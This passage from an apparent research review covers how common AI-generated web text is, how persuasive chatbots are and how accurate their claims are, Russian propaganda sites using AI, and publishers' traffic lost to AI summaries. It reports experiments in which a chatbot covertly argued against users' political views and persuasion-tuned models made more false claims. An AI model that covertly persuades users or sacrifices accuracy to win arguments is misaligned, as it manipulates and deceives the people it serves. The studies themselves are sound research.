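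The studies also differ in how they treat human writing edited by a model. Visokay and colleagues include it, while He and Govindan try to leave out writing that a model has only polished. In a test, He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged at most three of 328 sites with such polished writing. The difference seems to matter little for articles, since one of Graphite's three detectors classed only 1.9 percent of them as containing AI-assisted text.

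The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10 percent and the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages, because both studies used the same detector on the same archive. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and left out pages with little text. They calculate that without those steps the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English-language pages. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but even its low end is higher. Pew's cut-off was probably stricter, and Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. The higher estimate is more useful for pages with something to read on them, while the lower one describes everything a crawler collects, including pages with barely any text.

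### A plateau and an acceleration

In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two years, then stayed close to 50 percent for five quarters. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took this as a sign that the feared takeover had not yet happened. Visokay and colleagues, however, found that growth had sped up. They estimate that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

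A flat share of new articles is compatible with a rising share of all pages. If new pages make up a fraction r of the web each year, f is the AI share of new pages and S is the AI share of all pages, then S grows each year by about

r(f − S).

With f fixed at 50 percent, S keeps rising until it reaches 50 percent too.

But this does not explain why growth sped up. Graphite covers only English, so the fairest comparison is with English-only pages. From the figures in the two studies, f averaged about 35 percent in the earlier period and 50 percent in the later one, while S averaged about 9 percent and then 24 percent. The gap was therefore about 26 points in both periods, so growth should have stayed the same unless the web started to renew faster. Instead, growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

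One possible reason is that AI text is spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out. Its sample includes only articles with a date and a particular kind of markup, so it misses most product descriptions and service pages, as well as old pages that their owners have rewritten.

The acceleration may also be partly an error. Visokay and colleagues assume that their detectors' false positive rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When they let the rates drift gradually instead, in a trial on part of the data, the late rise became a decline, with a final level anywhere from 9 to 22 percent. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

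Detectors can also create a false plateau by missing text from newer models. This probably happened in He and Govindan's study, where the measured share of machine-written sites peaked at 25.0 percent in early 2025 before falling to 20.9 percent. Their inexpensive detector caught none of the 67 sites they made in September 2026 with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, so they treat their figures as minimums. Graphite's detectors missed on average less than 2 percent of test articles from three recent models, so the plateau it found in new articles looks real, at least up to March 2026. The amount of AI text across the web is probably still growing too, but the evidence that this growth is accelerating is weaker.

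Graphite suggests that publishers stopped expanding because AI articles do badly in search. If so, they stopped for the same reason Demand Media cut back after Google's Panda update. These shares, like those for AI-written spam, do not show how much people or models are publishing.

### What people come across

AI text is most common on the sites people are least likely to see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on links. In August 2026, 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked tier contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the most-linked. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. These tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant, whose AI text is unlikely to displace a news report or a medical reference work. The share was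 also lower on official sources, at about 6 percent on .gov and .edu addresses compared with 29.5 percent on .com.

PageRank's "random surfer" also gives a crude estimate of exposure. The most-linked tier has about 3 percent of the pages but 30 percent of the PageRank. If each tier is weighted by its share of PageRank, AI text would take up between 16 and 21 percent of the surfer's time, compared with 24 percent of pages. Links therefore reduce exposure to AI text, but not by much.

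Readers often find pages through a search engine. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, using the titles of articles on the advice site wikiHow. In 43.8 percent of the searches, at least one of the top ten results came from a machine-written site, and in 63.5 percent at least one of the top 20 did. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The true percentages are probably higher, because most of the sites in the results had too few suitable pages to classify.

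Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people wrote 86 percent of the articles that ranked on Google and AI wrote 14 percent, and that the AI articles tended to rank lower. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported these figures along with researchers' warning that current tools cannot give a definitive count.

The Bing and Google results are closer than they seem. The 43.8 percent includes every search that returned at least one machine-written site. Machine-written sites made up 13.6 percent of the sites that He and Govindan could classify, almost the same as Graphite's 14 percent of articles. If AI had written 14 percent of Google's results, scattered at random, 78 percent of top-ten lists would contain at least one AI-written result.

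Graphite concludes that AI content performs badly in search. AI articles make up 14 percent of ranked articles and 50 percent of new ones, but these shares aren't directly comparable because Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT. A fairer benchmark is the AI share of all English pages in 2025. Pew's count put it at about 7 percent of .com pages in the second half of the year, while Visokay and colleagues estimated around 20 percent of English-only pages. AI articles therefore did better than average on Google when measured against Pew's figure, but worse when measured against the other estimate. Their lower positions in search results are better evidence of a disadvantage, though this may partly be because new sites tend to have fewer links than old ones, whoever writes them.

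AI answer engines also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classed about 16 percent of the distinct pages the chatbots cited as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. Graphite's figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity was 18 percent. At 16 percent, an answer that cites five pages picked at random has a 58 percent chance of including at least one AI-generated page, and someone who reads only the answer will not notice. The pages available to these engines may also be less reliable than the web as a whole, because reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' crawlers, according to research cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos.

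None of these studies recorded what people clicked on or read. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but did not measure it. The web samples also leave out much of what people read on social media, because many major platforms are closed to Common Crawl and most posts are too short for a detector to classify. The studies are therefore reasonable measures of crowding out in the supply of text, but only weak evidence of how much attention cheap text takes from accurate text.

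### Who runs machine-written sites

Most machine-written sites exist to make money. In the Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or something to sell, on 79.6 percent of them, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. Many belong to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and health clinics, whose sites may contain little more than contact details, an appointment form and some generated articles. Personal sites and those of organisations are rarely machine-written, perhaps because their owners have a reputation to lose or nothing to gain.

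The sites that depend on advertising resemble content farms. They are more likely than other sites to use Google's AdSense (16.9 percent against 12.1 percent), so Google again pays for pages that its own search engine has to evaluate. They appear less often in advertising networks with stricter quality standards. Only 3.1 percent ask readers for subscriptions or donations, against 8.6 percent of other sites, and fewer use newsletter tools. He and Govindan infer that these publishers expect to earn from single visits rather than from returning readers. Akerlof's proposed remedies for the lemons problem depend on sellers who protect their reputations, and a publisher that expects only single visits has little reason to do so.

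Some owners run many sites. The group of 18 sites with 290,000 posts shares a single AdSense account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. At the $15 per article that Demand Media paid its freelancers, the posts would have cost more than $4 million. If each is a thousand words long, even an expensive language model could write them all for about $20,000.

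Another group of 32 near-identical sites carries no advertising. Its pages link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network in which site owners pay for links that raise their search rankings. The articles presumably exist to make those links look natural.

Many operators also use old web addresses. About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing results had existed before 2023, and a third of those had been nearly empty or inactive before ChatGPT. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Most of the other older sites seem to have switched from human writing to AI. On those with enough archived pages, the detector flagged 5.4 percent of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3 percent of later ones.

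Switching to machine writing also seems to have helped publishers produce pages faster. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured from sites that were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. The number rose to 2.3 times its earlier level at the typical machine-written site and fell to 0.7 times at the typical other site. A reader who trusted a site in 2021, before it switched, may not realise that its past record is little guide to the articles it publishes now.

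### Accuracy and variety

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the spread of AI text has made the web less accurate or less varied. They asked American adults whether they agreed with six common beliefs about AI text, and chose a measure for each belief. They then checked whether each measure changed with the AI share of new sites in monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025.

| As AI text spreads, there is supposedly... | Adults who agreed | What they measured | Correlation with AI share |
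|---|---|---|---|
| a narrower range of ideas | 61% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 (significant) |
| more false information | 75% | Share of claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 |
| more artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (significant) |
| less linking to sources | 70% | Links per thousand words | −0.12 |
| more words with less meaning | 61% | Repetitiveness of the text | −0.02 |
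| a more uniform style | 83% | Similarity of letter sequences | 0.24 |

The evidence was statistically significant only for the narrower range of ideas and the cheerful tone. The share of false claims fell slightly as AI text spread, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that AI text does no harm to accuracy. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles over 33 months. That is fewer than eight a month on average, so random swings in the monthly error rate could easily hide a real trend. The fact-checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on all five articles, which is less than two minutes per claim if each article had the maximum of five. Claims counted as errors only if evidence contradicted them, so invented details that nobody could confirm or refute did not count, although a publisher who checks nothing would probably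 print many of them. Comparing the error rates of AI-written and human-written pages on the same subjects would be a stronger test.

The loss of variety has better support, because Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI-written pages directly with other pages. The AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. However, these differences may partly reflect who uses AI. If plumbers and clinics advertise with AI while people with personal sites write for themselves, the AI pages will be more alike and more positive even if the model affects neither similarity nor tone. The comparison also does not show that any human-written page has disappeared, though readers may have to get past more near-identical pages to find an unusual one.

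## Is AI-written persuasion effective, and does it sacrifice accuracy?

In experiments, people who discuss a political issue with a chatbot change their minds more than people who discuss it with a champion debater. Chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that make them more persuasive tend to make those claims less accurate. But researchers paid people to have these conversations, and when a chatbot in everyday use added arguments that users hadn't asked for, it barely changed their views.

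### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 political positions. The paper reports 76,977 participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports more than 42,000, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

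A conversation with one of the leading models typically shifted opinion by about 10 points. The researchers tried several ways of increasing that effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
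| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the person's mind most. When this second model picked its replies, a small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the most advanced model or permission from the company that runs it.

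Asking for facts worked better than seven other instructions, including a simple request to be persuasive. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple request: framing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. On average, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75 percent among models whose developers had already trained them extensively for conversation.

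A model that makes more claims may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing this directly. They compared AI with several groups of people who had good reason to try hard, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public.

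The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of similar length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. People also enjoyed the slower conversations less, so the limits changed more than the number of claims. But their ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned, which supports the idea that AI persuades by giving people a lot of information.

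The same researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### False claims as a by-product

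In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

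The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and produce 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversation would therefore contain about three times as many accurate claims as the average one, but more than seven times as many inaccurate claims.

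False claims seem to be a by-product of a model producing many claims, rather than what makes it persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all conditions is more convincing. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

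The 2026 experiments suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had lied. In Akerlof's market for lemons, sellers can't get a higher price for quality that buyers can't recognise. Similarly, someone who wants only to win an argument has little reason to check their claims, at least until the audience finds out that some were false.

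AI-written persuasion does not have to sacrifice accuracy. Models trained to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations became 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

### A conversation and a page

Cheap content on the web consists mostly of pages, which are less persuasive than conversations. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A chatbot can respond to each objection and keep adding claims, whereas a page makes the same case to everybody. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

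If these were the only differences, a page would have about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. But everyone in the experiment read the message because the researchers put it in front of them. On the web, a reader has to find the page and stay long enough to reach the argument.

A chatbot that people already use avoids some of these obstacles, but its opportunities to persuade still depend on what they want to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the topic fitted naturally. The second and third groups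 used an ordinary chatbot, but the third finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. But a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect from the covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

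Part of the reason is that 40 percent of users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure explains only a small part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who heard the covert argument, it had about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Longer arguments would have made the persuasion easier to notice, and users already rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

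A company could probably do better than this by training a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and they paid participants to keep using the chatbot.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DCWeekly.org was a Russian influence operation's website, made to look like an American news site with fictitious journalists. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. At first, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From September 20, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles were accidentally published with notes from the model,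 including one describing the article as favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. Comparing with the two months just before the switch would exaggerate the increase, because the site had slowed down in those months. A measure of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the growing coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain all of this.

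To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both kinds increased agreement with the article's main point. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) had also found AI-written propaganda comparably persuasive.

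The site's old method cost almost nothing, so AI cannot have saved its operators much on writing. But AI let them slant articles from ordinary news outlets and reword them so that the text no longer matched the original. A search engine that penalises copied pages, as Google's did after its Panda update, would presumably have more trouble detecting rewritten ones.

Most of these articles seem to have served as background for the operation's real work, which was planting a small number of invented stories, such as a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, as did some members of Congress. Fresh news on many subjects makes a site look like the work of a real newsroom. This signal used to be expensive to fake, but AI weakened it, much as it weakened the cover letter.

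The study did not measure how many people read the site. Similar sites appeared soon after the site was exposed in December 2023. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes a Russian network called CopyCop that had more than 300 fake news sites and ran its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Is demand the real limit?

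In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their first premise is that demand, not supply, limits misinformation. People who want false stories that flatter their side can already find more than they could read, so adding more will make little difference.

The DCWeekly case is consistent with this. Its operators had plenty of partisan material to copy before they used AI, and there is no evidence that publishing more won them more readers. The covert chatbot could also produce any amount of text, but it depended on its users to raise a suitable subject.

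However, the premise is weaker for people looking for information. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe wants a true answer, but may find a false one if few reliable pages address the question. People can also be persuaded by arguments they did not want to hear. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a position before talking to AI supported it afterwards. Demand probably limits how much partisan falsehood people consume, but it protects them less when they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

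The second premise is that most people see little misinformation. The evidence on AI persuasion mostly supports this, since AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what publishers produce, and much of it is harmless. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts strong experimental results with a lack of real-world evidence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, though, because few people would notice a campaign that shifted opinion by one point, even if it decided a close election.

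The cost of reaching people also limits how much cheap text can help a campaign. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, about a quarter to a half less than the $100 it costs by traditional methods. Generating the text would cost a few cents, so most of the money presumably goes on getting somebody to read it.

The third premise is that better-quality misinformation adds little. This holds up well for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested messages by 24 models on Americans and found that persuasiveness rose less and less as models got larger. DCWeekly's articles did not become more persuasive with AI, and tailoring arguments to the person helped only slightly in the British experiments. The premise is no longer true for conversations,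 because the best models now persuade people better than champion debaters do.

Pages of ordinary quality might still persuade someone who sees enough of them. People tend to judge a claim more likely to be true after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how propagandists already post one message from many accounts. AI can reword each copy so that the posts look like the views of different people. This would matter most in social media feeds.

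Simon has since accepted that AI can be very persuasive, and now places more emphasis on how hard it is to get people's attention. That difficulty is the strongest part of the sceptical argument, but it depends on habits that could change. If many more people start asking chatbots how to vote, the paid conversations in these experiments will look less artificial.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

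AI also makes accurate persuasion cheap to produce. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a language model that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell and was still lower two months later. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials, slightly more than the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' own study.

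*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conspiracy theories that are still developing. The method also works on more ordinary mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and the conversations corrected it. Warning people that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28 percent, so a politician who attacks a chatbot's neutrality can weaken its corrections but probably not cancel them.

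The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people are naturally no more resistant to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them. Debunking, however, produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts.

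Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards can protect people who use a mainstream chatbot, but they don't stop an operation like CopyCop, which runs its own models and can remove any instruction.

Corrections also have to compete for attention, as propaganda does. The people in these experiments agreed to discuss their beliefs, but a committed believer at home may never start that conversation. A chatbot also needs facts to support its argument. It can answer somebody who doubts the moon landings because thousands of people documented them at the time. If a rumour spreads about a town's water supply after the local newspaper has closed, the chatbot may have nothing accurate to cite.

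## Are the producers of accurate information losing readers and income?

Many publishers of accurate information are losing readers from search engines. A reader may choose a cheaply produced competing page, or may get an AI answer drawn from the publisher's own work and never visit the site. The evidence for the second cause is much stronger, at least for sites that answer factual questions, and removing every machine-written page from Google would not bring back readers lost to AI answers.

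Nobody seems to have measured how many readers accurate publishers lose to cheaply produced pages. In Graphite's data, AI-written articles were a small minority of the articles that ranked on Google and tended to rank lower, which limits how many clicks they could have taken from other pages.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries on the results page, to all US users in May 2024. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) studied 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18 percent produced a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits to results pages without a summary. When there was a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent.

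Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others, so the comparison does not prove that summaries discourage clicking. A summary appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word but only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches. Someone who asks what year a war ended may find the answer on the results page and not click, even without an AI summary. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

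Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by hiding summaries from randomly chosen people. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed every summary for 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. The rest had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search, but so many of them dropped out that their results are only suggestive. Over 95 percent of people in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure.

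When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it made an average of 0.37 clicks to outside sites, about 40 percent fewer than the 0.62 made by people whose summaries were hidden. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that did not trigger a summary.

The experiment also weakens Google's objection to the Pew study. If summaries appeared mainly on searches that never lead to clicks, hiding them would make little difference. But in the first version of the paper, searches with a hidden summary led to an average of 0.61 clicks, almost as many as the 0.66 for searches that triggered no summary.

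Google has also said that the remaining clicks are "higher-quality clicks". If summaries mostly removed half-hearted visits, the remaining visits should have been longer. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people with and without summaries in how long they spent on sites or how often they left quickly. The two groups were also equally satisfied with their searches, though the survey did not test whether they had found the right answers.

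The effect across all searches was smaller because summaries appeared on only 41 percent of them. People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 clicks per search. Hiding the summaries would have added about 0.10, so summaries cut total clicks by about 16 percent. Clicks clearly fell on searches for information. Searches for a particular site or something to buy showed no clear effect, though there were fewer of them to measure.

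### How much traffic publishers have lost

Publishers' search traffic has fallen by more than that. Much of the evidence comes from Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for publishers. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the latest figure, which covers hundreds of publishers. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) also counted page views from every source. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) used estimates from Similarweb, another measurement company.

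| What the figures count | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Visits to publishers from Google Search | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Publishers' page views from all sources | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |
| US visits to top news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |

The last figure exaggerates the decline, because the US held a presidential election in November 2024. The 6 percent fall also follows an election year, and Chartbeat considers it normal variation.

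Total readership can stay fairly steady when search traffic falls sharply, because search is only one source of readers. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that search supplied 12 percent of those publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026. If a publisher gets a fifth of its page views from search, a 40 percent fall in search traffic reduces its total page views by 8 percent. Chatbots sent less than 1 percent of page views, so they have not made up the difference.

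Summaries probably don't explain the whole 40 percent. In the experiment, they cut clicks by about 16 percent compared with having no summaries, and Google already had them in July 2025. Publishers that mostly answer questions would lose more than the average site, and some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. Changes to Google's ranking may also have contributed. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is not the root cause, because the number of people going directly to publishers' sites or searching for them by name had been falling for some time.

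Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that over two years, search referrals fell by 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones. Competition from cheap content may be part of the reason, since the lemons model predicts that unknown publishers will lose most when readers can't judge quality. But the change tested in the experiment could also explain the pattern, because people type a famous newspaper's name into Google to reach its site, and the experiment found no clear effect on searches of that kind.

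The differences in losses between subjects are clearer evidence that AI answers are reducing traffic. Press Gazette reports that publishers specialising in lifestyle or practical information, such as weather, TV guides and horoscopes, were more likely to have lost traffic. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, quoted in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*, said that Google had largely kept AI summaries off searches about hard news. An investigation into a probation system may therefore lose few readers directly, but it could still lose its funding if the newspaper paid for it with advertising beside the TV listings.

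There is much less evidence on income than on clicks. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025. That period began two years before Google launched its summaries, so they can't have caused all of the fall.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia publishes its page views, so outsiders can study its traffic more easily than a newspaper's. Google launched AI search summaries in the United States months before it did in countries such as Japan and Brazil. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They compared views of 52,262 English articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after Google began testing summaries in March 2024. They estimate that summaries reduced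 views of the English articles by about 15 percent, with a larger effect on articles about culture than on those about science and technology.

That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that without summaries, an English article would have lost about 21 daily views, as its counterparts in other languages did. But English articles started with nearly ten times as many views. The paper's averages show that views fell by 16.6 percent in English and about 13.5 percent in the other languages combined. If English views would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as the others, summaries reduced them by only about 4 percent.

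A rough calculation also gives a smaller number. Suppose three-quarters of Wikipedia's readers come from search, AI summaries appear on 18 percent of searches, and each summary cuts clicks by 40 percent. Views would fall by about 5 percent, even if every reader of English Wikipedia were in the United States. The loss would be larger if summaries are more common on the kinds of questions that Wikipedia answers. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that the loss is about 5 percent of search referrals, though Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

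After improving its detection of bots that imitate people, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views over several months were about 8 percent lower than a year before. It attributed the decline to AI answers and to young people looking for information on social media. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but fewer visitors could mean fewer new editors and donors.

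At Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, AI has reduced contributions as well as visits. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these other sites. Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, and the comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from that earlier decline.

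Answers written with ChatGPT are unlikely to have caused Stack Overflow's decline, because the site banned them within a week of ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no similar decline in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in how highly users rated the remaining posts. This suggests that the drop in questions removed useful posts along with poor ones, and not just questions that others had already answered, whose loss would do little harm. The decline looks like the start of the process in the knowledge-collapse model, in which people get good answers privately and less public knowledge is left for others.

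### The cost of checking submissions

Volunteers also lose time reading and rejecting submissions that took little effort to write. The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, began paying people in 2019 to report security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that more than 15 percent of submissions described real flaws until the end of 2024, but fewer than 5 percent did in 2025. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report, so the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 10 hours to at least 30.

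AI may not be responsible for all of this. Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the year's submissions were AI slop. Removing those would have raised the share of real flaws only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Many of the other reports were wrong too, and the reward gave people a reason to send them. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

AI can help maintainers too. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent the curl project a long list of possible defects, which led to about 50 fixes. He had checked his findings first, which saved the volunteers some of that work.

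Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors have allowed administrators to delete an article immediately if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it, such as references that don't exist. The usual deletion discussion lasts a week.

### When fakes help a trusted newspaper

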